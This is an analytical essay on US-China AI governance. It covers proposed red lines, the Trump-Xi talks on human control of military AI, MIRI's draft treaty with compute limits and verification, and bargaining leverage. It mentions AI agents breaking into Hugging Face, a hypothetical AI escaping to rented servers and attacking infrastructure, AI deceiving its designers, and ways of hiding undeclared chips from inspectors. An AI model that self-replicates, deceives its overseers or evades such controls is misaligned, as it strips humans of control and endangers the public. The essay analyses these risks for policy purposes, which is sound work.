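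Biosecurity is probably the easiest area for a joint red line, since neither government wants a model to help a terrorist with a pathogen. Cyber operations are much harder because both states have hackers, and a line would have to separate the spying they intend to continue from attacks they could both renounce. Most accusations of model theft are directed at China. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, accuses Beijing of an "aggressive campaign" that includes illicitly copying the abilities of American models, so Beijing would see a ban as an accusation.

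The September agreement on crisis communications moves broadly toward what Triolo proposes on military escalation. The two militaries are to sign a memorandum as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which does not mention AI. A better telephone line would help if an autonomous drone fired on a ship, but it would not establish for either navy which autonomous actions were forbidden.

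MacCarthy and Schonander think Triolo's red lines go beyond what anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase of talks. They would discuss red lines only after gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is more willing to discuss them now. Her agenda includes red lines in nuclear command and loss of control in autonomous systems, but she warns that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone. So an American draft presented for signature would probably fail even if Beijing did not object to its contents.

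### The scientists' lines

Scientists had already drafted red lines that deal directly with loss of control. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, held a meeting in Beijing. Signatories of the resulting statement included Andrew Yao, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The statement contains five red lines, each of which leaves something for a tester to decide.

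| Line | What the scientists would rule out | What a tester would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | An AI that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Whether a broad instruction such as "finish the job" counts as approval |
| Power seeking | An AI that acts to increase its power and influence unduly | How much is undue |
| Weapons | An AI that substantially increases anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | What the AI's help should be compared with |
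| Cyberattacks | An AI that can by itself carry out attacks causing serious financial loss or equivalent harm | How to estimate a loss without causing it |
| Deception | An AI that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four lines | How to catch a system that is good at this |

The group wanted developers to prove that their systems would stay within the red lines, governments to register the most powerful models, and researchers to build the tests before any system came close to crossing a line. That was good advice, but some of the wording is now out of date. Several of the lines forbid an ability, and a model that can do a programmer's work for a day can certainly copy files to another server. Banning the ability to self-copy would rule out most models now on sale, so a usable red line would have to forbid the act of self-copying or require safeguards against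 it.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to the red line on cyberattacks, and whether they crossed it depends on how one counts the damage. No government had adopted the red line, so nobody had to decide. The ban on unapproved self-improvement may fare even worse, now that Chinese and American laboratories openly want AI to help build its successors. They could still pursue that aim if humans had to approve each new version, as Fang Binxing has proposed in China, but a laboratory in a hurry would resent such a rule.

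In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The signatories left the choice of lines to governments, which made it easier to collect signatures but left negotiators to argue first about what to ban. Negotiators would have fifteen months, slightly longer than Biden and Xi's diplomats had needed to agree on one sentence.

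Washington rejected the general approach within days, when the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed centralised international control of AI. Many Chinese experts favour the UN, the forum he dismissed. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh with contributors from Tencent, Alibaba Cloud and Shanghai AI Lab, calls for a UN-centred system. The two countries therefore disagree about which forum should set red lines as well as what those red lines should be.

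With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Washington and Beijing have signed no such agreement. Trump and Xi will probably meet once more before the deadline, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but their remaining agenda is mostly tariffs. The Global Call will almost certainly miss its target.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met separately in Shenzhen on 19 November, before the talks with Putin. Trump later promised "joint guardrails" but gave the public little detail. He had also spoken of guardrails after the Beijing summit in May, and when reporters asked what kind he meant, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026).

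Bessent was more specific on 20 November, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's term for AI). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's major achievements.

His wording shifted from "any military decisions" to a rule that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later to one that no major operation should begin without a human. Warships have for decades carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. A rule covering any military decision would prohibit those guns, while one limited to major operations would allow them but require someone to define "major". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed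 to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

The official Chinese account does not mention a military agreement or guardrails. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi tells Trump that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view. Elsewhere in the article, it says "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship. State media choose such phrases with care, so Beijing probably did not want the AI remark to read as a commitment.

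Bessent may have given his account in good faith. If Xi said that AI must always stay under human control and Trump nodded, an American official could fairly conclude that this covered military decisions, and a Chinese official that nobody had agreed to a rule about weapons. Beijing may also have agreed to more than it chose to publish. But without a shared statement of what they agreed, the two governments have not drawn a joint red line. The 2024 statement was a firmer achievement by that standard.

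At this meeting the American side claimed the more specific restriction, while Xi kept to a principle he had been repeating since July. This counts against the expectation that Beijing will push for limits on AI and Washington will resist them, but only slightly, because Trump also warned at the meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews.

### Whether nuclear launch is a unique case

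The 2024 statement may be a poor model for other red lines. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, calls it sensible but thinks that nuclear weapons are "likely a class of one". He sees no other military capability in which Washington and Beijing would willingly give up the advantages of AI. A president gains nothing from a machine that can start a nuclear war without him, but he gains a good deal from one that finds targets faster than the enemy can, especially if the enemy has such a machine too. McGuire also expects Beijing to treat any limit on Chinese AI as arms control, which leading Chinese military strategists have described as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages.

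Sullivan draws the opposite lesson from the same sentence. He thinks it showed that the two countries can manage risks while competing hard, and that it gave later diplomats a foundation. He points out that the rules for nuclear weapons took years to devise and decades of diplomacy to maintain. On this view, a statement that is easy to agree to serves as practice, because officials learn whom to call and what wording the other side will accept before trying something harder. Agreeing to the statement was also not entirely easy for Beijing, because it opened a gap with Moscow.

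Later events weaken this argument. The governments held no further official talks on AI risks until 2026. The change of American president explains much of that gap, but a habit that ends when the staff changes is a weak one. Shenzhen does not settle the matter. Even if Bessent's version is right, a commander who approves a plan in the morning and lets AI choose targets all afternoon still counts as "involved", so neither military has given up anything it wanted.

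McGuire offers a different explanation, that rivals accept real limits after a scare. He writes that nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow produced no substantive results until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that the hotline and the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed within nine months. China has no memory of a similar crisis. The explanation is useful but too simple, because the two superpowers had already accepted limits in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. They and ten other countries agreed to ban military bases and nuclear explosions from Antarctica. Neither superpower needed missiles there, so they gave up little, but they still agreed to let the other signatories inspect their stations. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 took a similar approach.

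The Antarctic case suggests that red lines requiring little sacrifice are worth having if compliance is easy to verify. The 2024 statement included no easy way to do so. The case doesn't show that such agreements lead to more demanding ones, because keeping weapons off a continent where nobody wanted them did not by itself get any removed from elsewhere.

McGuire's objection is also narrower than it sounds, because it concerns military capabilities. An AI that copies itself without permission is of no use to a general or a company. Banning it resembles banning an unauthorised nuclear launch, because both rules help the people in charge keep control of a decision. McGuire grants that the two countries share an interest in preventing the release of models with certain dangerous capabilities, such as those that could help terrorists obtain biological weapons. So there are probably several red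 lines that both countries could accept, though he is right that offensive hacking and battlefield targeting are not among them.

The main burden of a ban on self-copying is checking compliance. Tests delay releases, and an inspector looking for escaped copies may learn how a laboratory builds its models. Verifying what happens on AI chips, which matters far more for a treaty, would raise the same worry. Governments might therefore agree on the ban quickly but argue for years about how to test for violations.

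### Declared lines and enforced lines

Leaders can declare a red line without taking any of the four steps. The two presidents could make the nuclear statement without believing that AI might escape human control, because they only had to want to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves. A declaration about AI copying itself would make more sense if its signatories believed in the danger, but they could sign it just to have a successful summit.

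Enforcing a red line requires four things of a government. Its officials must believe the risk is real, or they will not pay for good tests. They must also rank that risk above falling behind when a line is crossed. For example, if the country's best model has just copied itself and a rival is two months behind, they must still switch the model off as agreed. The government must make its developers submit to testing before release, and it must report crossings that the other side would never have discovered on its own.

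Joint red lines do not depend on Beijing worrying more than Washington about losing control of AI. They bind both governments, so the one less willing to enforce them determines how strict they can be.

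## A treaty to halt superintelligence

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Unlike red lines, which would leave developers free to build ever more capable models, its fifteen articles would commit a coalition led by the United States and China to halting the advance towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. The MIRI researchers think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify this. They don't expect governments to adopt the treaty soon, but they want a text ready in case leaders become frightened enough to need one.

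The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell before training a model whether it will be able to do that, so the treaty limits things that inspectors can count.

### What the draft would prohibit

The main limits are on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on a chip.

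| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved methods only, with written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would cover training runs smaller than those behind the leading models of 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models but could not train better ones, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

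The treaty would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared, monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every such cluster. Somebody with a small undeclared cluster could do little harm, because 16 H100s can perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second and would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

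That calculation holds only while training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²², and the same 16 chips could train it in nine days. The draft therefore also restricts research into better general training methods, ways to spread training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Scientists could not publish or teach the prohibited parts of this research.

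The research ban may be harder to accept than the limits on computation, because both governments would have to police what scientists study. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, whom a determined government could probably monitor. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and it would be very hard to detect a few of them working on an unusual idea with ordinary computers.

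### Inspections and the use of force

An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. A party that suspected a secret project could request a "challenge inspection", and the suspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's decision. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

The Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, which is a serious flaw because Beijing and Washington could each veto any inspection in their own country. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models its inspections, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

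As a partial remedy, Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China each run their own verification effort, using their intelligence services, and that either could act alone on credible evidence of a violation. Except in emergencies, the country taking action would start with measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, it could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

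Suppose American intelligence found signs of a banned training run near Chengdu and Beijing vetoed an inspection. Under the treaty, Washington could not inspect the site but might be allowed to bomb it. The threat of bombing might deter a small country, but few people would rely on a nuclear power's promise not to retaliate. Removing the veto over inspections would make the treaty safer but harder to agree on.

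Leaving would be difficult as well. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, before it left, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still be a target of Protective Actions afterwards. These terms protect the other members from a country that joins, builds up its industry and then races ahead. They also mean that a government would join only if it were very worried and expected to stay worried.

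### How verification would work

A year before the draft treaty, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worked out how two rival governments could check on each other's chips. Their approach to a limit on large training runs has roughly six steps:

1. Governments declare their AI data centres and register the chips inside. Inspectors count a random sample, and cameras make sure that no chips leave. Inspectors also follow new chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make them.
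2. Inspectors set aside hardware that is too weak or too scarce to support a large training run.
3. Operators log what the remaining chips do. Inspectors re-run some of the logged jobs in a data centre that both governments trust and compare the results.
4. Inspectors limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 might have fast links inside it but only slow links to the outside, which are enough for sending text to users but not for the constant exchange of data that a large training run needs.
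5. The operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a banned run.
6. Intelligence services, interviews and whistleblowers help to uncover chips that nobody declared.

In the fifth step, even a small gap in the inspectors' accounting could hide a training run at the treaty's limit. By the draft treaty's figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach that limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. Inspectors who accounted for 99.9 percent of the centre's time over a year would still leave nearly nine hours unexplained, enough for three such runs. Unless training methods had improved, a run of that size would produce only something like a 2025 model, so a government that wanted superintelligence would have to cheat on a much larger scale. The low limit therefore gives inspectors some margin for error, and the slow connections add to it by making large runs difficult.

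Undeclared chips are a harder problem. A government could split 100,000 chips among 20 sites and train one model across all of them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each site of 5,000 chips would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. They therefore prefer to track chips from the factory rather than search for suspicious buildings. But Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for all 20 sites, and inspectors could not track those chips from the factory because they left it years ago.

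Governments could start physical inspections within a year. Chips that securely report their own location would take at least two years to develop, and many of the other technical tools need years of research. Scher and Thiergart note that access can often make up for missing technology, since an inspector who can enter a building and read the code does not need specialized chips. A treaty that came into force soon would therefore be the most intrusive kind, because it would rely on this access. Governments might guard the code as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons.

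Progress in AI has also weakened the 2025 draft. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before models could do much to speed up AI research, because after that inspectors would have to monitor how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. In August 2025 they thought that models were not obviously that capable. By September 2026, the Center for American Progress had reported that a leading laboratory said AI was already helping to automate the development of its successors. Slowing the connections between chips would do little to prevent this, because the measure is designed to let people keep running existing models. A treaty written now would probably need rules, missing from the draft, on how people use models.

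### A worried China in the verification study

Scher and Thiergart describe three possible futures in which governments might need verification, and stress that these are not predictions. In one, an American company working with its government develops an AI in early 2026 that can do almost any job a person can do remotely. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. Beijing fears that the Americans will use the system to set off an intelligence explosion, and threatens war. To avoid a conflict that could turn nuclear, the two governments agree to let China verify that American AI development is moving slowly. Most of the monitoring takes place in the United States because China has few chips. To compensate for its limited access to the technology, China might get the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

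China is extremely worried in this story, more so than the United States, but it fears a superintelligent AI in an adversary's hands rather than loss of control, so the story doesn't illustrate the premise. Washington signs to avoid a war, not because it has come to share China's view of AI. Some Americans cite Chinese fear as a reason to expect a treaty, but a treaty based on this kind of fear would put far more Chinese inspectors in American data centres than American inspectors in Chinese ones.

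Another of the three futures does involve loss of control. In the late 2020s, an AI escapes, copies itself to rented servers and attacks critical infrastructure, killing hundreds of people. Both governments recognise that worse could follow and agree to restrict training. This agreement doesn't require either government to be more worried than the other, but it comes only after a disaster. The OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 resembled a mild version of this scenario, without the deaths. Two months later, Washington and Beijing agreed to a channel for reporting incidents but did not agree to limit training.

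### MIRI's list of promising signals

In a July 2026 memo, MIRI also lists twelve items that it presents as signs that China wants to coordinate on "the problem of AI".

| Speaker | Loss of control or extinction | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and official texts | Xi's July 2026 speech; UN ambassador Zhang Jun in 2023 | Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang on reckless competition; Xi and Biden on nuclear weapons; Premier Li Qiang on global governance; the Foreign Ministry's governance initiative; a general passage from the Bletchley Declaration |
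| Scientists and policy scholars | Andrew Yao on deceptive models, in an entry on China's AI safety institute; Yi Zeng at the UN Security Council; Zeng's open letters and interview; Zeng and Xue Lan on a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders; Xiao Qian on existential risks | None |

The people who would sign a treaty speak less plainly about the danger than others do. Only two of the seven official entries concern loss of control, while the five other entries all at least touch on it or on extinction. The sorting involves some judgement. The entry on the safety institute opens with a general statement about governance, and Xue's remark on the panel was about fragmented international agreements. But moving one or two entries would not change the pattern.

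The scientists' entries also rely heavily on Zeng, who directs an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and features in four of the five. He told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term, and he has compared how a superintelligence would see humans to how humans see ants. He also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. That letter is the only call for a pause in the memo, and no Chinese official in the memo offers to halt anything.

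Zhang came closest when he told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". His statement, made three years before Xi's, does address loss of control, but being able to stop a system is different from agreeing not to build it. Ding warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. He proposed robust rules negotiated through the United Nations.

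The safety institute is weaker evidence of Beijing's concern about loss of control than it looks. According to a June 2025 Carnegie Endowment study, which MIRI cites on who leads the institute, the Chinese government probably backed the institute mainly to take part in global discussions, and Chinese leaders' immediate priority was AI innovation for economic growth.

MIRI's memo disproves the claims that Chinese leaders never mention loss of control and that Beijing refuses to discuss AI governance. But MIRI chose the entries because they were promising, so they don't show how common such statements are, how they compare with Chinese worries about falling behind, or whether American officials say less. The security minister's list of six risks, for example, would not qualify for the memo because it left out loss of control.

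One test of the memo is whether someone could compile a similar list for a country with no plans to stop. This is easy to do for the United States. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman of OpenAI calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", Dario Amodei of Anthropic putting the chance of a civilisational catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and Elon Musk calling AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. All three men run companies that are racing to build more powerful AI. A Chinese analyst who read only those quotations might wrongly conclude that American industry was about to halt development.

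### Whether China would stop if America did

In American politics, evidence of Chinese concern is mainly useful for answering the objection that a halt would let China get ahead. Bessent raised this objection in September, saying that America can't pause because the Chinese won't. *The Selfish Moratorium* quotes an earlier version from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The usual reply is that Chinese leaders are worried too, and so would stop if America did.

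Beijing could worry more than Washington about losing control of AI and still refuse to halt. Suppose America has already stopped, and Beijing is deciding whether to do the same. If Beijing carries on, it gains the lead, which it values at *W*, but runs a risk *p* of a disaster that would do it harm *L*. It has reason to stop only if *pL* is greater than *W*. If *L* is 100 and *W* is 10, Beijing stops only if it puts the risk above 10 percent. It would therefore carry on if it put the risk at 5 percent, even if Washington put it at only 2 percent.

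China could also easily take the lead if the United States paused alone. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would then catch up in around six months. The risk *p* is what remains once the Americans have stopped. The Center for American Progress believes Beijing mainly fears American laboratories, and if so, Beijing would think that remaining risk small.

If Chinese leaders believed that a superintelligence would escape the control of whoever built it, they would gain nothing by winning the race and would want to stop for their own sake. *The Selfish Moratorium* presents a 2026 paper in which Roussel and colleagues argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. This is plausible for governments with that belief, but almost nothing in the public record shows that China's leaders hold it. Even the Chinese advisers who told Sheehan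 and Zhuang of their growing interest in pacing were a minority in a sceptical community.

Bessent's claim is no better supported. Washington has not, on the public record, offered a mutual, verified halt, so Beijing has had no such offer to refuse. Beijing did reject Amodei's call for a slowdown, but that call came from a company and included tighter curbs on Chinese AI. The most anyone can fairly say is that China would probably not stop on its own. Nobody knows what it would do if the United States proposed that both countries stop.

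Even if China agreed to a treaty, Bessent might not change his mind. On the same day in September, he said that if China pulled away from America on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). In June he had told the Economic Club of New York that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", as quoted in an article posted by Senator Banks's office (2026). He has treated both Chinese refusal and Chinese willingness as reasons to keep developing AI.

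Evidence of Chinese concern could still persuade other Americans. A senator who would support a halt but assumes China would never negotiate one might change his mind after reading MIRI's memo. The memo should persuade him that an offer is worth making, but not that Beijing would accept it.

### Why verification cannot supply the will to sign

Distrust and unwillingness are separate obstacles to a treaty. Verification helps when a government wants a mutual halt but fears that its rival will cheat. Better inspections won't persuade a government that would rather keep racing even if it were certain that its rival would comply.

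Let *v* be how much better a government thinks a halt that everyone observes would be than the race. Let *q* be the chance that its rival cheats without being caught, and *d* the harm this would do. The government should sign if *v* is greater than the expected harm, *q* times *d*. With *v* at 4 and *d* at 20, it refuses when *q* is 30 percent, because the expected harm is 6. If inspections cut *q* to 10 percent, the expected harm falls to 2 and it signs. But a government that prefers the race, so that *v* is below zero, refuses even when *q* is zero. Good verification could also deter a government that was willing to sign only because it planned to cheat.

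Scher and Thiergart explicitly assume worldwide political will comparable to America's after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and ask only what verification could add. They also hope that good verification mechanisms could encourage governments to negotiate. That hope is reasonable for governments whose main worry is cheating.

Verification also requires political will, because a government has to let the inspectors in. The draft treaty would oblige each party to protect whistleblowers and to offer asylum to those from other countries. Beijing would have to accept that a Chinese engineer who told the United States about a hidden data centre could get asylum there. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *local detours on a narrow path*, criticises a similar treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI for making unrealistic assumptions about how one-party political systems work. The same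 criticism applies to the draft treaty, because it would require the Chinese Communist Party to protect people who make unauthorised disclosures, whom it now punishes.

Even if Washington and Beijing both wanted a treaty, they would have trouble negotiating the details. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (June 2026) argued that neither government had an institution combining the technical ability to evaluate models with authority over national security. This is easier to fix than a lack of will, but fixing it would take time that a frightened government might not have.

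Scher and colleagues suggest one way to reach the treaty gradually. The presidents would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their governments would then set up secure channels, confidentially tell each other about their most powerful systems once a year, and give notice of major training runs. They would accept the limits only after testing ways to monitor chips. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to an incident channel but to none of the disclosures. This approach would let each side see whether verification works before relying on it for safety, though either could stop at any stage.

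The treaty requires all four steps from both governments. Their leaders must believe that the danger is real, although Scher and colleagues note that some might support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or a rival's military advantage. They must rank the danger above falling behind, possibly for decades. They must stop their companies from training better models and their scientists from doing some kinds of research. They must also keep to these limits when a rival seems to be cheating. Verification helps mainly with this last step. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. The treaty would still need Washington's signature even if Beijing has since become the more worried of the two.

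## Using Chinese concern as leverage

A treaty needs enough worry in both capitals, and it gains nothing if one side worries more. Leverage depends entirely on the difference.

### Why worry weakens a bargainer

Someone who badly needs a deal will accept worse terms to get it. The mathematician John Nash gave the standard account of this in 1950. Each side has a no-deal value, which is what it can expect if the talks fail. The surplus is the extra value that agreement creates, calculated as the total worth of the deal minus both no-deal values. In Nash's solution, each side gets its no-deal value plus half the surplus.

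Suppose a deal to limit frontier AI is worth 100 to the two governments together. Without one, Washington would have 30, and Beijing, which is more frightened of an uncontrolled race, would have 10. If they split the surplus of 60 equally, each gets 30 on top of its no-deal value, so Washington ends up with 60 and Beijing with 40. Swapping the no-deal values would reverse this result. These numbers are only illustrative.

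Washington's share is 50 + (*d*ᵂ − *d*ᴮ)/2, where *d*ᵂ and *d*ᴮ are the two no-deal values, so only the difference between them affects the split. If both governments are frightened and each has a no-deal value of 10, a deal becomes more attractive because the surplus it creates rises to 80. But they still divide the 100 equally, so neither side gains leverage.

For Beijing's greater worry to give Washington leverage, it must also concern something that only Washington can fix. If Chinese leaders fear that a Chinese model will escape, they can slow their own laboratories without a deal. They need one only if they fear what American laboratories might release.

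Washington must also be willing to walk away. A threat to keep racing unless Beijing makes concessions is credible from a government that thinks it can handle the risk, but not from one that expects the race to end in catastrophe.

### Fear of escape and fear of a stronger rival

Beijing might want limits on American AI because it fears that an AI will escape its makers' control, or because it fears that American AI will do what its makers want and give them military and economic dominance. The premise is only about the first fear, loss of control.

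If Beijing fears losing control of AI, it has reason to accept limits on everyone, including its own developers. If it instead fears a stronger American rival, it would rather limit only the Americans or buy the chips it needs to catch up, and would accept limits on its own developers only in exchange for limits on American ones.

Beijing's fear of a stronger rival is much better documented than its fear of losing control of AI. The security minister's list of six risks included foreign technology monopolies but not runaway AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who saw the Mythos model as a weapon in a rival's hands, saying that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun".

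### McGuire's "maximum pressure"

McGuire set out the most developed leverage strategy for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in May 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing. Before he worked on AI for Biden, he was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He believes that Beijing's main worry about AI is falling further behind, and that it sees safety talks as a way to get American technology, as he thinks it did in Geneva in 2024. He considers three ways to change its mind:

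1. Washington could loosen export controls, let China catch up, and hope that it keeps its promises.
2. Washington could tighten the controls, widen its lead, and negotiate from strength.
3. Washington could leave its policy alone and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating.

He rejects the first as a gamble on Chinese goodwill and the third as a gamble on a disaster. He favors the second, his "maximum pressure", and would accept a dialogue alongside it if it covered only safety and left out export controls.

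He puts the American lead at eight months and thinks that much tighter controls could stretch it to 18 or 24 months. He writes that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, so it relies on American chips that it buys through loopholes, smuggles in, or uses remotely through cloud services. He regards AI models as the most powerful hacking weapons ever made and writes that their capability doubles every four months. If that pace continued, an eight-month lead would mean a fourfold advantage and a 24-month lead a 64-fold one.

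McGuire expects a gap like that to alarm Beijing so much that it would negotiate for "even modest constraints" on American AI. His strategy therefore relies on Beijing's fear of a stronger rival. He doubts that Beijing is concerned about safety, so he can't be cited in support of the premise, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

McGuire's main evidence is China's record on arms control. Beijing has long refused substantive arms control agreements with the United States. Some Chinese military strategists believe that the Soviet Union's concessions in such talks weakened it and contributed to its decline. An official who shared that belief would see a cap on Chinese AI as the beginning of a defeat. McGuire also says that China has a poor record of keeping the commitments it does make, though he doesn't name one that it broke.

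This record is good evidence that Beijing resists limits on its weapons when it is behind, which weakens the case for pushing it further behind. The United States has had a far larger nuclear arsenal than China since China's first test in 1964, and this has not produced the kind of agreement McGuire wants. He could reply that China could accept being behind because a few hundred warheads are enough to deter an attack, whereas a country with much weaker AI may have no comparably easy way to deter one. That argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

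McGuire's view of compliance also changes with the size of the American lead. He thinks an agreement now would be impossible to verify and that China would be unlikely to keep it. After a campaign of maximum pressure, he expects China to comply because it would fear that Washington would use its superior AI to detect cheating and would then retaliate. American models might well help analysts find an undeclared data centre, but his deal depends on a detection ability that Washington would first have to develop.

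Pressure could also remove Washington's reason to negotiate. A bigger lead lowers Beijing's no-deal value but also raises Washington's. If Washington's rose to 95 while Beijing's stayed at 10, the two would add up to more than the deal is worth, and no split could satisfy both sides. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins." A president who believes that has little reason to accept constraints on American AI while America is winning. McGuire therefore needs a lead big enough to frighten Beijing but small enough that Washington still wants to negotiate.

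### Anthropic's scenarios and Bessent's claim

Anthropic published its two scenarios for 2028 in the same month. In the one it favours, Washington has closed the loopholes in its export controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the United States has "significant leverage" to get Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, trade and other matters. In the other, Washington does not act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries because they are cheap, and Beijing helps to write the rules.

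Anthropic thinks the first scenario is achievable based on estimates of computing power. It cites McGuire's analysis that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Another study it cites estimates that with stronger restrictions, the United States would have access to about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. China would then have about 9 percent of the American total. McGuire's 2 percent figure is much lower because he counted only what China produces in a year. China would be much weaker under this policy but would still have a large AI industry.

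The company wants an American lead mainly to keep China's government from using the best AI for automated repression and military advantage over democracies. It also gives two safety reasons. The first is leverage, because it thinks talks with Chinese experts go best when America is far ahead. The second is that laboratories running neck and neck will skip safety work to release models sooner, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. The second argument is stronger because it holds even if Beijing is unafraid and takes no part in talks. But a lead over China does not stop American laboratories from racing each other.

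Anthropic acknowledges that a growing number of researchers in China's laboratories and policy community worry about AI safety, but finds that practice lags behind. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. The paper doesn't explain how a larger American lead would persuade the other ten to publish theirs. Anthropic competes with these laboratories for customers, which is a reason to check its argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

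Bessent offers a simpler version, that the Chinese are willing to talk because America is ahead. But America was also ahead in 2025, when the two governments held no official talks on AI risk, and McGuire himself writes that Beijing had long sought a safety dialogue. An American lead may help explain why Beijing wants to talk, but it doesn't explain when the talks happen, and agreeing to talk falls far short of making concessions.

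### Amodei's plan for slowing down while staying ahead

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, combined tighter chip controls with an appeal for Chinese cooperation. Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow down because AI had begun to speed up the creation of its own successors and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, without halting training.

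His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

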